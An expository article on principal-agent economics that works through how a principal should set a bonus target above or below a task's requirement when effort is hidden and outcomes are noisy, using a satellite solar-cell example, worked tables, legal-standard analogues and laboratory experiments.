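# Setting targets for a delegated task with an uncertain outcome: when to ask for more, or less, than the task requires

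## The delegation problem: requirement, target and bonus

A firm that hires a contractor, or a manager who hands a job to a subordinate, usually sees the result and little else. The other side's effort is hidden, and luck also affects the result. Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that does the work the agent. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, counted this relationship among the oldest and most common in social life. One ordinary way to pay an agent is a bonus for reaching a target, and the principal must then decide whether to set the target at, above or below the level the task requires.

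*A Principal-Agent Model of Systems Engineering Processes with Application to Satellite Design* (Safarkhani, Kattakuri and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a satellite builder who hires a specialist to develop solar cells. In 2008, state-of-the-art silicon cells were 19 percent efficient. Suppose the mission needs 20.5 percent, and the satellite would be short of power with anything less and gain nothing from anything more. From data for 2001 to 2008, Safarkhani and colleagues estimate that each extra million dollars of research spending per firm was associated with a gain of 0.035 percentage points, with a scatter of 0.15 points around the trend. On those figures, the missing 1.5 points cost about $43 million on average, and a contractor who spends exactly that has only an even chance of meeting the requirement.

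The obvious target is 20.5 percent, and it would be the right one if spending determined efficiency exactly. A target of 20.3 percent would then produce a useless cell, while 20.7 percent would add nearly $6 million of work that the builder would have to pay for and gain nothing from. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, makes the general point that without uncertainty, the principal can offer a wage that just makes the job worthwhile, pay it only if the result reaches the best level, and pay nothing otherwise. Hidden effort then does no harm, because the result reveals it. In a worked example by Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, the principal wants an effort of 0.77, which yields output worth about 57. Paying a wage of 37 if output reaches that level, and zero if it falls short, gets exactly that effort.

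Because the outcome depends partly on luck, the principal cannot tell from it how hard the contractor worked. A cell at 20.3 percent may come from a contractor who slacked or from a diligent one who had a bad year.

### The model

It helps to rescale quality so that zero is the state of the art and 1 is what the task needs. The level that the outcome must reach is the requirement, r, so here r = 1. Quality then follows

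q = a·e + σξ

where e is the agent's effort, as a share of the most it can supply, and runs from 0 to 1. The number a is the expected quality at full effort, which makes it the agent's capacity limit. Safarkhani and colleagues expect a to be higher for a more skilled agent and lower for a mature technology, where further gains come hard. The last term is luck: ξ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ, the noise, sets how much the draw matters. In the solar case σ is 0.15 points of scatter divided by the 1.5 points needed, or 0.1.

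Effort costs the agent c·e. For a contractor, c is roughly what the same people and equipment would have earned on its next most profitable project. The principal gains V if q ≥ r and nothing otherwise. The agent receives a fixed payment w, plus a bonus B if q reaches the target T. T need not equal r.

Treating quality as linear in effort is a simplification. Safarkhani and colleagues defend it because the project is short, and they expect the relationship to become nonlinear over longer periods. The all-or-nothing V is also a simplification, since few real buyers would throw away a cell at 20.4 percent.

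Two functions do most of the arithmetic. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw comes out below z. It equals 0.50 at z = 0, 0.84 at z = 1 and 0.977 at z = 2. Since the bell curve is symmetric, the agent's chance of reaching the target is

Φ((a·e − T)/σ)

The numerator is the agent's safety margin, the amount by which expected quality exceeds the target, and dividing by σ expresses it in standard deviations. An agent succeeds 50% of the time if it aims exactly at the target and 84% of the time if it aims one standard deviation above it. The principal's safety margin is measured from r instead of T, so the principal gets what it needs with probability Φ((a·e − r)/σ).

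The second function, φ(z), is the height of the bell curve at z, which is also the rate at which Φ rises there. It is 0.40 at z = 0, 0.24 at z = 1 and 0.05 at z = 2. An extra tenth of a standard deviation of margin therefore raises the chance of success by about four percentage points for an agent at the threshold, but by only half a point for an agent two standard deviations above it.

The normal distribution also matters here because it has no bounds. Any result is possible at any level of effort, so a miss doesn't prove that the agent slacked. Holmström considers a bounded case, in which luck adds between 0 and 1 to effort, with every value equally likely. A threshold set at the right effort level works perfectly there despite the noise, because an agent that supplies that effort can never fall below the threshold, and any result below it proves that the agent supplied less.

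The principal first offers w, B and T on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the agent accepts or declines. If the agent accepts, it chooses its effort, which the principal does not see. Luck affects the outcome only after this choice, so the agent cannot wait for a good draw and ease off. Both sides then observe q, and the principal pays the amount set in the contract. Laffont and Martimort (2001) note in *The Theory of Incentives I* that this sequence assumes there is no bargaining and that a court will enforce the terms.

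In the standard model, both sides also know a, c and σ, so the principal can work out what the agent will do without watching it. But the agent acts on its beliefs about these numbers, which may be wrong. Sinander (2024), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, distinguishes two such errors: overrating one's own influence on the result and expecting good results in general. Until stated otherwise, the agent's beliefs are correct.

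### Hidden effort as a subject

Moral hazard is the problem caused by hidden effort. Pay can depend only on the outcome, so the agent may choose what suits it at the expense of the whole. The term comes from insurance, where a policyholder with full cover has less reason to lock the door. Laffont and Martimort stress that moral hazard requires both hidden effort and differing aims. Hidden effort would be harmless if the agent wanted what the principal wants, and a principal who could see everything could write the effort into the contract.

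The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) quotes Adam Smith's remark that company directors could not be expected to watch over other people's money as carefully as partners watch over their own. The mathematical work came two centuries later. By Holmström's account, James Mirrlees was the first to study in general how to motivate an agent whose diligence nobody can observe. His paper, *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, circulated from 1975 but was not published in a journal until 1999. Holmström had met the problem as a young planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where factory managers wanted to know which numbers to give headquarters so that their plants would get investment funds. His *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gave the theory the form that most later work uses. Mirrlees received the Nobel prize in economics in 1996 and Holmström,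 with Oliver Hart, in 2016.

### Two constraints and a floor

Any contract the principal offers has to pass two tests. The survey *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) includes both in its first set of equations, and a numerical example shows how they work. Let V = 100, c = 20, a = 2, σ = 0.1 and r = 1. If the agent uses half of its capacity, at a cost of 10, expected quality equals the requirement. Suppose the target is also 1 (T = 1) and there is no fixed payment. The table gives the agent's expected bonus minus its cost of effort, for bonuses of 20 and 10.

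| Effort | Expected quality | Chance of reaching T | Agent's net, B = 20 | Agent's net, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 5.8 | −2.6 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 7.5 | −2.2 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.999 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | −10.0 |

The incentive constraint requires that the agent prefer the intended effort to every other level, including none. With a bonus of 20, an effort of about 0.60 satisfies the constraint, because less effort would reduce the chance of earning the bonus too much, and more effort would cost more than the extra chance is worth. With a bonus of 10, any positive effort loses money, so the agent does nothing. Without noise, the work would cost exactly 10, and a bonus slightly above that would be enough. Noise means the same target requires a larger bonus, because the agent has to put in extra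 effort as a margin of safety and still sometimes misses the bonus.

The participation constraint requires that accepting the contract be at least as good for the agent as its best alternative. Suppose the contractor could earn a net 10 on another job, beyond what is already included in c. The contract with a bonus of 20 offers it only 7.5, so it declines. Adding a fixed payment w of 2.5 raises the offer to 10, which satisfies the constraint. Because the contractor receives w whatever the outcome, w adds the same amount to every row of the table and doesn't change the contractor's choice of effort.

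If the alternative is worth nothing, the contractor keeps an expected 7.5 more than would just compensate it. This surplus is a rent, and an unconstrained principal would take it back by setting w = −7.5, in effect charging for the job. Limited liability, the rule that the agent's pay cannot fall below some floor, prevents this. Here the floor is zero, so an agent that misses the target may be paid nothing but never owes money. The principal can still try to reduce the rent by changing the bonus or the target.

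When the floor keeps pay from being negative and the agent's alternative is worth zero, the participation constraint is always satisfied, because the agent can sign, do nothing and lose nothing. The principal's only problem is then motivating effort.

### Selling the project to the agent

In one arrangement, hidden effort causes no loss to either party and the target should equal the requirement. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average pay, pays the principal a fee F at the start and then collects the whole value V if q ≥ r. In the model's notation, w = −F, B = V and T = r. Rasmusen calls this selling the store, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls it a franchise contract.

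To see why it works, write down what the agent now expects to earn:

V·Φ((a·e − r)/σ) − c·e − F

Principal and agent together expect

V·Φ((a·e − r)/σ) − c·e

since payments between them cancel. The two lines differ only by F, and F does not depend on effort. Whatever effort makes one as large as possible does the same for the other. The agent, looking after nobody but itself, chooses the effort that is best for both.

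With the numbers above, that effort is about 0.64. It costs 12.7, meets the requirement with probability 0.997 and leaves a joint surplus of just under 87. The fee only divides the surplus, so a principal with all the bargaining power can charge nearly 87. The principal keeps that fee whatever the outcome, because the agent bears any later gain or loss.

When the agent stands to gain all of V, its effort needs no correction, so moving the target away from r lowers the joint surplus. If the bonus stays at 100 and T rises to 1.1, the agent raises its effort to 0.69, but the added reliability is worth less than the added effort, and the surplus drops to 86.3. If T falls to 0.9 instead, the agent cuts its effort to 0.59. It then misses the requirement more than 4% of the time, and the surplus drops to 84.

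The fee is a problem because a contractor whose work costs under 13 would have to find 87 before starting. In Rasmusen's example, a Broadway producer could earn 100 elsewhere, and the show is equally likely to bring in 500 or lose 100. To buy the show, the producer would have to pay the investors 100 and also bear the loss if it flopped. Producers go to investors because they lack the money or do not want to take the risk.

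Letting the agent pay later doesn't help much either. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* studies a version in which the agent owes a fixed sum in every case and learns what conditions are before it chooses its effort. When conditions are bad, the agent ends up worse off than if it had never signed, so the arrangement works only if institutions are strong enough to hold the agent to the contract. Bankruptcy law, clauses that permit breach, and the limited liability of shareholders all make that harder.

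The other obstacle is risk aversion, which remains even when the agent has plenty of cash. At a fee of 87, the solar contractor nearly always gains about a third of a unit, but roughly once in three hundred projects it loses almost 100. Its average gain is zero, which is enough for a risk-neutral agent. A risk-averse agent, which will accept a lower average for less variation, refuses unless the principal cuts the fee. Holmström's 1979 paper assumes a risk-averse agent because the moral hazard problem can disappear with a risk-neutral one.

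So most principals pay a bonus much smaller than V. With a bonus of 20 and the target still at the requirement, the agent in the example stops at an effort of 0.60, and the project fails about once in fifty attempts, compared with once in three hundred at the best effort. Stopping there is sensible for the agent, because reaching the target is worth less to it than meeting the requirement is worth to the principal.

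## How an agent responds to a target when the outcome is uncertain

To find exactly where the contractor with a bonus of 20 stops, suppose it adds a small amount of effort, Δ. Expected quality rises by a·Δ, which is a·Δ/σ standard deviations, so the chance of reaching the target rises by φ(z)·a·Δ/σ, where z is the agent's safety margin in standard deviations. Multiplying by B gives the value of that extra chance, and the effort costs c·Δ. The agent carries on as long as the gain exceeds the cost and stops where the two are equal:

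φ(z_A) = cσ/(aB)

Here z_A is the margin, in standard deviations, at which the agent stops. In the example, the right-hand side is 20 × 0.1/(2 × 20) = 0.05. The bell curve falls to 0.05 at 2.04 standard deviations above its centre, so the contractor aims for an expected quality of 1 + 0.1 × 2.04 = 1.204, which takes an effort of 0.602.

Writing out the formula for the bell curve and solving gives

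z_A = √(2·ln(aB/(cσ√(2π))))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio aB/c is the amount of expected quality the agent could produce if it spent the whole bonus on effort, here 2. A larger ratio means a wider margin. In units of quality the margin is σ·z_A, so the agent's effort is (T + σ·z_A)/a. If that comes to more than 1, the agent has hit its capacity limit, and the most it can do is work flat out.

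### The second solution, and the option of doing nothing

The bell curve is symmetric, so it also has a height of 0.05 at 2.04 standard deviations below the centre, where expected quality is 0.796 and effort is about 0.40. The gain from a little more effort equals its cost there too, but this is the worst level of effort the agent could choose. Slightly less effort would save the agent more than it gave up, and slightly more would move it towards the steep part of the curve, where each unit of effort adds more to the chance of success than the unit before. At an effort of 0.40, the contractor has spent 8 and has a 2% chance of the bonus, for an expected loss of 7.5.

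The second derivative of the agent's payoff, −B·(a/σ)²·z·φ(z), confirms this because it is negative when z is positive (a maximum) and positive when z is negative (a minimum).

As effort rises from zero, then, the agent's payoff first falls into a valley, climbs to a peak and falls again. An agent standing at zero effort sees only the downhill slope, and the calculus that finds the peak cannot tell whether the peak is higher than the starting point. Someone has to compare the two directly. With no effort the agent still reaches the target by luck with probability Φ(−T/σ), so it works only if

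B·Φ(z_A) − (c/a)·(T + σ·z_A) ≥ B·Φ(−T/σ)

With the bonus of 10 that left the agent idle, the equation for z_A still has a positive solution, at an effort of 0.58. A principal who solved only the equation would expect a 95% success rate, but the agent would do no work.

In this example, the agent starts to work when the bonus reaches about 12.2, compared with 10 without noise. Its effort then jumps from zero to 0.59. Whatever the bonus, it never chooses a small effort, because that would leave it in the low part of its payoff curve.

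### More noise, same bonus and target

Noise has two opposing effects on the margin. When σ rises, each standard deviation of safety requires more quality, and so more effort. The agent therefore chooses a margin of fewer standard deviations, but each one is larger. Differentiating the formula for z_A shows that the margin σ·z_A changes at the rate z_A − 1/z_A as σ rises, so it grows while z_A is above 1 and shrinks once z_A is below 1. The margin is largest where σ = 0.242·aB/c.

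With T = 1, c = 20 and a = 2 unchanged, doubling the bonus to 40 shows the whole path. The bonus is then four times the cost of bringing expected quality up to the target.

| Noise σ | z_A | Margin σ·z_A | Effort | Chance of reaching T | Net if it works | Net if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
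| 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 18.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 14.0 | 6.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| 1.6 | none | none | 0 | 0.27 | none | 10.6 |

The agent gives up when σ reaches about 1.51. Just below that point, it still works at three quarters of its capacity and earns the bonus 63% of the time. Just above it, the agent makes no effort and earns the bonus by luck a quarter of the time. The agent has already stopped working by the time σ reaches 1.6, where the equation has no solution because the bell curve is never as high as 0.4.

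The last two columns show why it stops. More noise steadily reduces what the agent earns by working and increases what it earns by doing nothing. An agent that could choose how risky to make its work would therefore have reason to choose less risk if it planned to work and more if it planned to do nothing.

Adjusting effort does little to protect the agent from the extra noise. When σ rises from 0.30 to 0.33, the agent's expected net falls by 0.58 if it keeps its effort the same, and moving to the new best effort recovers only 0.04. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, make the same point about companies that face vague regulation. Because a company's original level of care was already the best one, a small change in care brings almost no benefit, while the greater chance of the regulator's disapproval harms it directly. They use this to explain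 why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules, even if those rules are less favourable.

A σ of 1.5 is extreme, because luck then typically moves the result by one and a half times the whole advance the task needs. In the solar-cell case, σ was 0.1. But how much noise the agent tolerates depends heavily on the bonus. At a bonus of 20, the margin peaks at a σ of 0.48 and the agent gives up at 0.60. At a bonus of 12, it gives up at about 0.09, so even the noise in the solar-cell case would be too much. With any bonus below about 17, the agent quits while its margin is still growing, so the principal sees effort rise with uncertainty and then stop altogether, without a gradual decline.

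### A harder target

The target T does not appear in the equation for z_A. With a constant cost per unit of effort, the agent keeps the same margin whatever the target, so raising T by 0.1 raises expected quality by exactly 0.1, as long as the agent keeps working.

With a bonus of 20 and a σ of 0.1, the agent's expected net is 17.5 − 10T, where T is the target. It falls to zero at a target of about 1.75, when the agent is using 98% of its capacity. The agent quits at that point because the bonus no longer makes up for the effort, even though the agent still has a 98% chance of earning it.

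With a bonus of 40, the agent responds differently to high targets. It reaches full capacity at a target of about 1.76 and keeps working at that level as the target rises further, while its chance of success falls from 99% to 50%. At a target of 2.0, a 50% chance of the bonus is worth 20, which just covers the cost of its effort, and at higher targets it gives up.

Constant costs make the collapse abrupt. In many jobs the first hours are cheap and the last ones expensive, because the agent has to turn down better work or skip sleep. Suppose effort costs 20e² instead of 20e, with a bonus of 20 and a σ of 0.8. The cost of a little more effort is now 40e, and the condition for the best effort becomes

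φ((2e − T)/0.8) = 0.8e

The left-hand side is at most 0.399, the top of the bell curve, so effort is at most 0.50. The agent reaches that maximum only when expected quality, 2e, equals the target. Effort is 0.44 at a target of 0.5, peaks at 0.50 at a target of 1.0, then falls to 0.43 at 1.3 and 0.18 at 1.5. The agent gains little from more effort when expected quality is well above the target, because it will probably succeed anyway, or well below it, because it will probably fail.

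At the peak, the agent earns the bonus only half the time. If T differs from r, the task itself may succeed more often or less often than that.

The peak also requires that the agent prefer working to giving up. In this example it does, because it expects 5.0 from working and 2.1 from doing nothing. If σ were 0.1, the agent would give up once the target reached about 1.8, even though working would still give it a 95% chance of success. It would never get near the point where expected quality equals the target. A target that the agent has an even chance of meeting therefore gets the most effort only when noise is substantial.

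Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, prove a much more general version of the result. They study contests among identical, risk-neutral players whose performance is effort plus luck, and who must meet a minimum standard to win a prize. The standard that gets the most effort is at a mode of performance (a peak in the distribution of results), however the organiser divides the prize money. If luck follows a bell curve, the only mode is expected performance. If every player who passes receives the same prize, the players don't compete with one another, and each is in effect offered an individual bonus for reaching a target.

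The finding also holds when players compete, though this is less obvious. A player's extra effort changes the outcome only when luck has left that player level with the best rival's result or the standard, whichever is higher. These close calls are most frequent when the standard is set where results are most likely to fall.

How many players pass the best standard depends heavily on how luck is distributed. If luck has a long upper tail and its most likely value is also its lowest, every player passes, much as almost all university staff "meet expectations" in their annual reviews. With other distributions, nobody may pass. In the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military contest for driverless cars, the best vehicle covered 7.32 miles of a 142-mile course. Drugov and colleagues point out that DARPA wanted to encourage work in the field more than to solve one specific problem.

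The organiser in the model treats the prize money as already spent, like a department head with a fixed pool for raises. An organiser who could keep unawarded prizes would set the standard higher. The analysis covers only equilibria in which all players choose the same effort.

### Uncertain legal standards

A similar problem arises in law. A railway must take "reasonable" care to stop its sparks from setting fire to neighbouring fields, but it has to choose its precautions before it knows what a court will consider reasonable. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed how a risk-neutral party would behave. The uncertainty in their model is about the standard, whereas in the bonus model it is about the result. They note that the party's incentives at the margin are the same, since in both cases more care gradually raises the chance of passing.

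Let x be the level of a harmful activity, such as the risk of fire, and H(x) the harm it causes to others. The party is liable with probability F(x) and then pays for all the harm. Let x* be the level that is best for everyone together. At x*, the party's private gain from slightly more of the activity is

[1 − F(x*)]·H′(x*) − F′(x*)·H(x*)

where the prime marks a rate of change. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the party expects to escape paying for, because the court may not hold it liable. This pushes it towards too little care. The part after the minus sign is the cost of a higher chance of being liable for everything, and it pushes the party towards too much care. Earlier work on crime had mostly left that second effect out, because it treated the chance of punishment as something that only the police could change.

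If courts are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve, the two effects balance when the standard deviation of those errors is about 0.8·H/H′. Below that level the party over-complies, and above it the party under-complies. When each accident does the same damage and x is the probability of one, H/H′ equals x*. A railway whose ideal fire risk is 10% would then take too much care if the standard deviation of the court's errors were below about 8 percentage points, and too little if it were above. Errors that are equally likely in either direction do not cancel out, contrary to what some earlier writers suggested.

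The safety margin depends on how much more the party pays for just missing the standard than for just meeting it. Calfee and Craswell compare full liability with a rule under which the party pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed. Under that rule a near miss costs almost nothing, so the second effect disappears and uncertainty can only lead to under-compliance. By contrast, an agent that narrowly misses the target for a bonus loses the whole bonus.

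Calfee and Craswell also consider a regulator that tightens the nominal standard, the one the courts aim at. A party that already does more than the nominal standard requires will take more care, but will increase it by less than the standard rose. A party that does less than the standard requires may take even less care, a result they call paradoxical, if the probability of meeting a given standard drops off steeply enough below the nominal standard. This is the same downward slope as in the bonus model with rising effort costs.

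Later writers have disagreed about how much the over-compliance matters. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, concludes that less uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions. In the bonus model, whether this holds depends on whether one measures effort or the chance of passing. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.97, the agent in the table raises its effort from 0.62 to 0.98, but its chance of passing falls from 99% to 84%.

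Uncertainty also leads agents with different costs to aim for different levels of quality. With no noise, every agent that finds the bonus worth earning does exactly enough to reach the target. With a σ of 0.5 and a bonus of 20, an agent with c = 20 aims for a quality of 1.48, and one with c = 10 aims for 1.76. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2026) argues that this can be useful when a single standard covers people with very different costs of care. It finds that uncertainty worsens the incentives of people with intermediate costs and improves those of people at the extremes, so the net effect depends on the mix of costs.

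### Two experiments

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the legal prediction in the laboratory. Participants chose how much of an activity to undertake while facing a threshold they did not control, and the experimenters changed how variable that threshold was. The average choices followed the predicted pattern. Participants over-complied, choosing less of the activity than an efficient standard called for, only when variability was low. As variability increased, they eventually chose more than the standard called for.

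Individual behaviour fitted the theory less well. In the theory, identical agents who face slightly more noise all change their margin by the same small amount. Hoeppner and Lyhs found that even minimal variability made individual choices so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated behaviour. A principal who relied on the average response would see it only across many agents, and could be badly wrong about any one of them.

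The evidence on harder tasks comes from *Give me a challenge or give me a raise* (Alekseev, 2021). In the experiment, 98 students at Georgia State University each played 15 to 19 rounds eligible for payment. In each round they chose an effort level from 0 to 100% for a project that could succeed or fail. A round offered $10 or $20 whatever happened, plus a bonus of $20 or $40 for success. The cost of effort was deducted from these earnings and rose with the square of the effort level, reaching $10 or $20 at full effort. Project difficulty ranged from 0 to 1, and the chance of success was the average of the effort level and one minus the difficulty. At the end, a computer picked one round at random for payment.

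Mean effort rose from 0.57 at a difficulty of 0 to 0.65 at 0.5, then fell to 0.54 at 1. Doubling the bonus from $20 to $40 raised effort from 0.53 to 0.64, so moving from an easy project to a moderately hard one raised effort nearly as much as doubling the bonus. The bonus's effect on effort was 0.08 larger on hard projects than on the easiest ones.

This pattern must have a different cause from the similar hump that the bell curve produces. Under Alekseev's formula, ten more points of effort always add five points to the chance of success, however hard the project is. A risk-neutral student should therefore put in the same effort at every level of difficulty, and should double it when the bonus doubles, which the students did not come close to doing. A risk-averse student should work steadily less as difficulty rises, so neither kind of student would produce a hump.

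Alekseev attributes the hump to how people perceive probabilities. In the best-fitting model, the students treat chances below about 25% as smaller than they are and chances above that as larger. They treat a 1% chance, for example, as only 0.007%. On a very hard project, success therefore feels close to hopeless even if a student works harder. On a very easy one, it already feels nearly assured. The students' perceptions would thus have produced the S-shaped response to effort that the experiment's design had left out. Most studies of choices between lotteries find the reverse, that people overrate small chances. Alekseev suggests that the work setting or the feedback after every round may explain the difference.

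Effort did not generally collapse either. At the highest difficulty, the average student still chose more than half of full effort, even though that gave only about a 27% chance of success. This is unsurprising because, under the linear formula, the chance of success rose at the same rate at every level of effort. A 2008 study by Richter and colleagues, described by Alekseev, came closer to showing the sudden stop. Students memorised sequences of letters that were shown on a screen for less time as the difficulty increased. Their cardiovascular response, which the researchers used as a measure of effort, increased up to the "high" level of difficulty and dropped sharply at the level the researchers had made impossible.

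## When the best target is above the requirement and when it is below

A principal who can predict the agent's response can choose the target with that response in mind. In standard deviations, the agent's safety margin is z_A = (a·e − T)/σ and the principal's is z_P = (a·e − r)/σ. Subtracting one from the other gives

T − r = σ(z_P − z_A)

The target is above the requirement exactly when the project succeeds more often than the agent earns the bonus, because an outcome is more likely to meet a lower threshold. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every contract, good or bad. A satellite builder who asks for more than the mission needs will sometimes receive a usable solar cell and owe no bonus, while one who asks for less will sometimes pay the bonus for a useless cell. Which is better depends mainly on whether the contractor can work harder.

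### An agent with effort to spare

Take the earlier example, with V = 100, c = 20, a = 2, σ = 0.1 and r = 1. The agent is risk-neutral, its pay cannot fall below zero, and its best alternative is worth nothing. If the principal could buy effort at cost, it would keep buying until a little more effort cost as much as the added chance of success was worth:

φ(z_P) = cσ/(aV)

The agent stops at φ(z_A) = cσ/(aB), the same condition with the bonus B in place of the project's value V. Since B is smaller than V, the agent stops at a higher point on the bell curve, with a narrower margin (z_A < z_P). The target should therefore be above the requirement.

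In the example, the principal wants a margin of 2.72 standard deviations, which means an expected quality of 1.27. With a bonus of 20, the agent keeps a margin of only 2.04. The principal can close the gap with a larger bonus or a higher target, but the two have very different costs.

| Target T | Bonus B | Effort | Project succeeds | Agent earns bonus | Expected pay | Principal's expected gain |
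|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.7 | 0.56 | 0.896 | 0.961 | 11.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.00 | 12.2 | 0.59 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 11.8 | 84.5 |
| 1.00 | 20.0 | 0.60 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 19.6 | 78.3 |
| 1.00 | 100.0 | 0.64 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| 1.09 | 13.2 | 0.64 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| 1.20 | 14.3 | 0.69 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 13.9 | 86.1 |

When the target equals the requirement, the agent puts in the efficient effort of 0.64 (the level that is best for both parties together) only if the bonus equals the whole value of the project, which leaves the principal with nothing. Raising the bonus from 20 to 100 adds only 0.68 standard deviations to the agent's margin. Raising the target increases expected quality by the same amount as the target, and the principal only has to add enough bonus to cover the extra work.

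The best available target is 1.09. Raising it to 1.20 adds about 1.2 to the cost of the agent's effort but only about 0.3 to the project's expected value, because the project already succeeds 99.7% of the time.

To find the best contract directly, note that the agent has no rent when its expected bonus just covers its effort, B·Φ(z_A) = c·e. Combining this with the agent's stopping condition removes both B and c:

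φ(z_A)/Φ(z_A) = σ/(a·e)

At the efficient effort, a·e is 1.27 and the right-hand side is 0.079, which gives z_A = 1.82. The target is then 1.27 − 0.18 = 1.09, and the bonus is 12.7/0.966 = 13.2. In practice the principal would pay slightly more, since an agent with exactly zero rent has no reason to prefer accepting the task to declining it.

A target below the requirement would make the agent's margin wider than the principal's, so by the two stopping conditions it could produce the efficient effort only if the bonus B were greater than the project's value V. With a target of 0.95, the bonus would have to be about 440 for a project worth 100, and the principal would pay it more often than the project succeeded. A principal who kept this target and cut the bonus to 11.7 would make money, but the project would fail about one time in ten.

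The principal can sometimes get the efficient effort even from an agent that can't pay a fee up front. Park (1995), in *Incentive Contracting under Limited Liability*, studied how far a performance bonus can achieve this. Kim (1997), in *Limited Liability and Bonus Contracts*, derived the exact condition under which some contract succeeds, and showed that a bonus is the most efficient form of pay. In the example, the bonus comes extremely close, because an idle agent has practically no chance of reaching a target eleven standard deviations away. When an idle agent has a real chance of reaching the target by luck, some rent remains, and the principal does better to ask for less than the efficient effort and so pay a smaller rent. *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012) describes this general result.

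A court can set a penalty and a standard, just as someone delegating a task can set a bonus and a target. Calfee and Craswell show that a fixed fine would produce the right level of care if it equaled the harm from a little more of the activity divided by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. Similarly, the bonus B equals the cost of a little more effort divided by the resulting increase in the chance of reaching the target.

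The contract with T = 1.09 leaves the agent barely willing to work, so a small error about the agent's costs can ruin it. If c were 21 instead of 20, the agent would expect to lose 0.6 by working and would do nothing, and the principal would miss a gain of 87. Raising the bonus by 1 would remove this danger and cost the principal about 1. A principal unsure of its estimates should do this or set the target a little lower.

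### More noise, while capacity lasts

As σ rises, the principal wants a wider margin in units of quality. The agent also widens its margin, but by less, so the principal has to raise the target to make up the difference. With the same a, c and V, the best target is 1.04 when σ is 0.05, 1.09 at 0.1, 1.19 at 0.2 and 1.37 at 0.4. The target exceeds the requirement by roughly nine-tenths of a standard deviation in each case, which a principal with these parameters could use as a rule of thumb.

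The agent's costs have a smaller effect. When effort costs more, the principal accepts less reliability, so the target needs to exceed the requirement by less. At σ = 0.1, the best target is 1.11 if c is 10 and 1.06 if c is 40.

All this assumes that agents work harder when the target goes up. *Performance thresholds, effort and risk-taking* (Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. In its model, an agent first responds to a rising threshold by working hard enough to pass even in bad conditions. Once that takes too much effort, the agent works only hard enough to pass in good conditions, so its effort drops sharply. In the experiment, 1,092 participants counted zeros in grids of digits and could also choose how risky to make the return on their work. Relatively high thresholds raised average effort, while a low threshold had little or no effect. That supports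 raising the target, at least up to a point. The averages show less clearly where effort drops, because the same threshold was high for some participants and low for others.

### An agent at its limit

As noise increases, the effort needed eventually exceeds what the agent has. With a = 2, this happens when σ reaches about 0.49. For a harder task, it happens at a much lower σ.

Suppose the requirement is still 1, but the agent can raise expected quality only to 1.2 at full effort, so a = 1.2. Measuring money as a share of the project's value, let V = 1 and c = 0.05, so full effort costs 5% of what the project is worth. The agent reaches its limit when σ is about 0.063. At higher σ, the principal would like a margin wider than 0.2, which the agent can't provide. At σ = 0.2, for instance, the principal would want an expected quality of 1.56.

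The target can no longer increase effort. It only has to be compatible with full effort, and many targets are. The contracts below are all compatible with full effort at σ = 0.2.

| Target T | Bonus B | Agent earns bonus | Expected pay | Project succeeds | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.055 | 0.917 | 0.050 | 0.841 | 0.791 |
| 1.00 | 0.059 | 0.841 | 0.050 | 0.841 | 0.791 |
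| 1.20 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.841 | 0.791 |
| 1.40 | 0.315 | 0.159 | 0.050 | 0.841 | 0.791 |

A risk-neutral agent doesn't mind whether it has a 92% chance of a small bonus or a 16% chance of a large one, provided the average bonus covers its costs. A risk-neutral principal has no reason to mind either, because the agent makes full effort in every row.

The range has a lower end because an agent with too easy a target can ease off and still be fairly sure of the bonus, so the principal has to pay more to keep it at full effort. At a target of 0.85, the bonus would have to be 0.097, and nearly half of the expected pay would be rent. The smallest bonus that gets full effort without this rent is 0.055, at a target of 0.92. With e = 1, the earlier equation becomes φ(z_A)/Φ(z_A) = σ/a. The cost c has dropped out, so an agent with higher costs needs a larger bonus but not a different target.

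So a target below the requirement is possible here, but risk neutrality gives no reason to choose it. If anything, a higher target is slightly better, because an idle agent may reach an easy one by luck, and the principal then has to pay enough to make working better than idling. At σ = 0.4, this raises expected pay to 0.0511 at the lowest target in the range, compared with 0.0501 at a target of 1.2. The difference is a thousandth of the project's value, so almost any other consideration will outweigh it.

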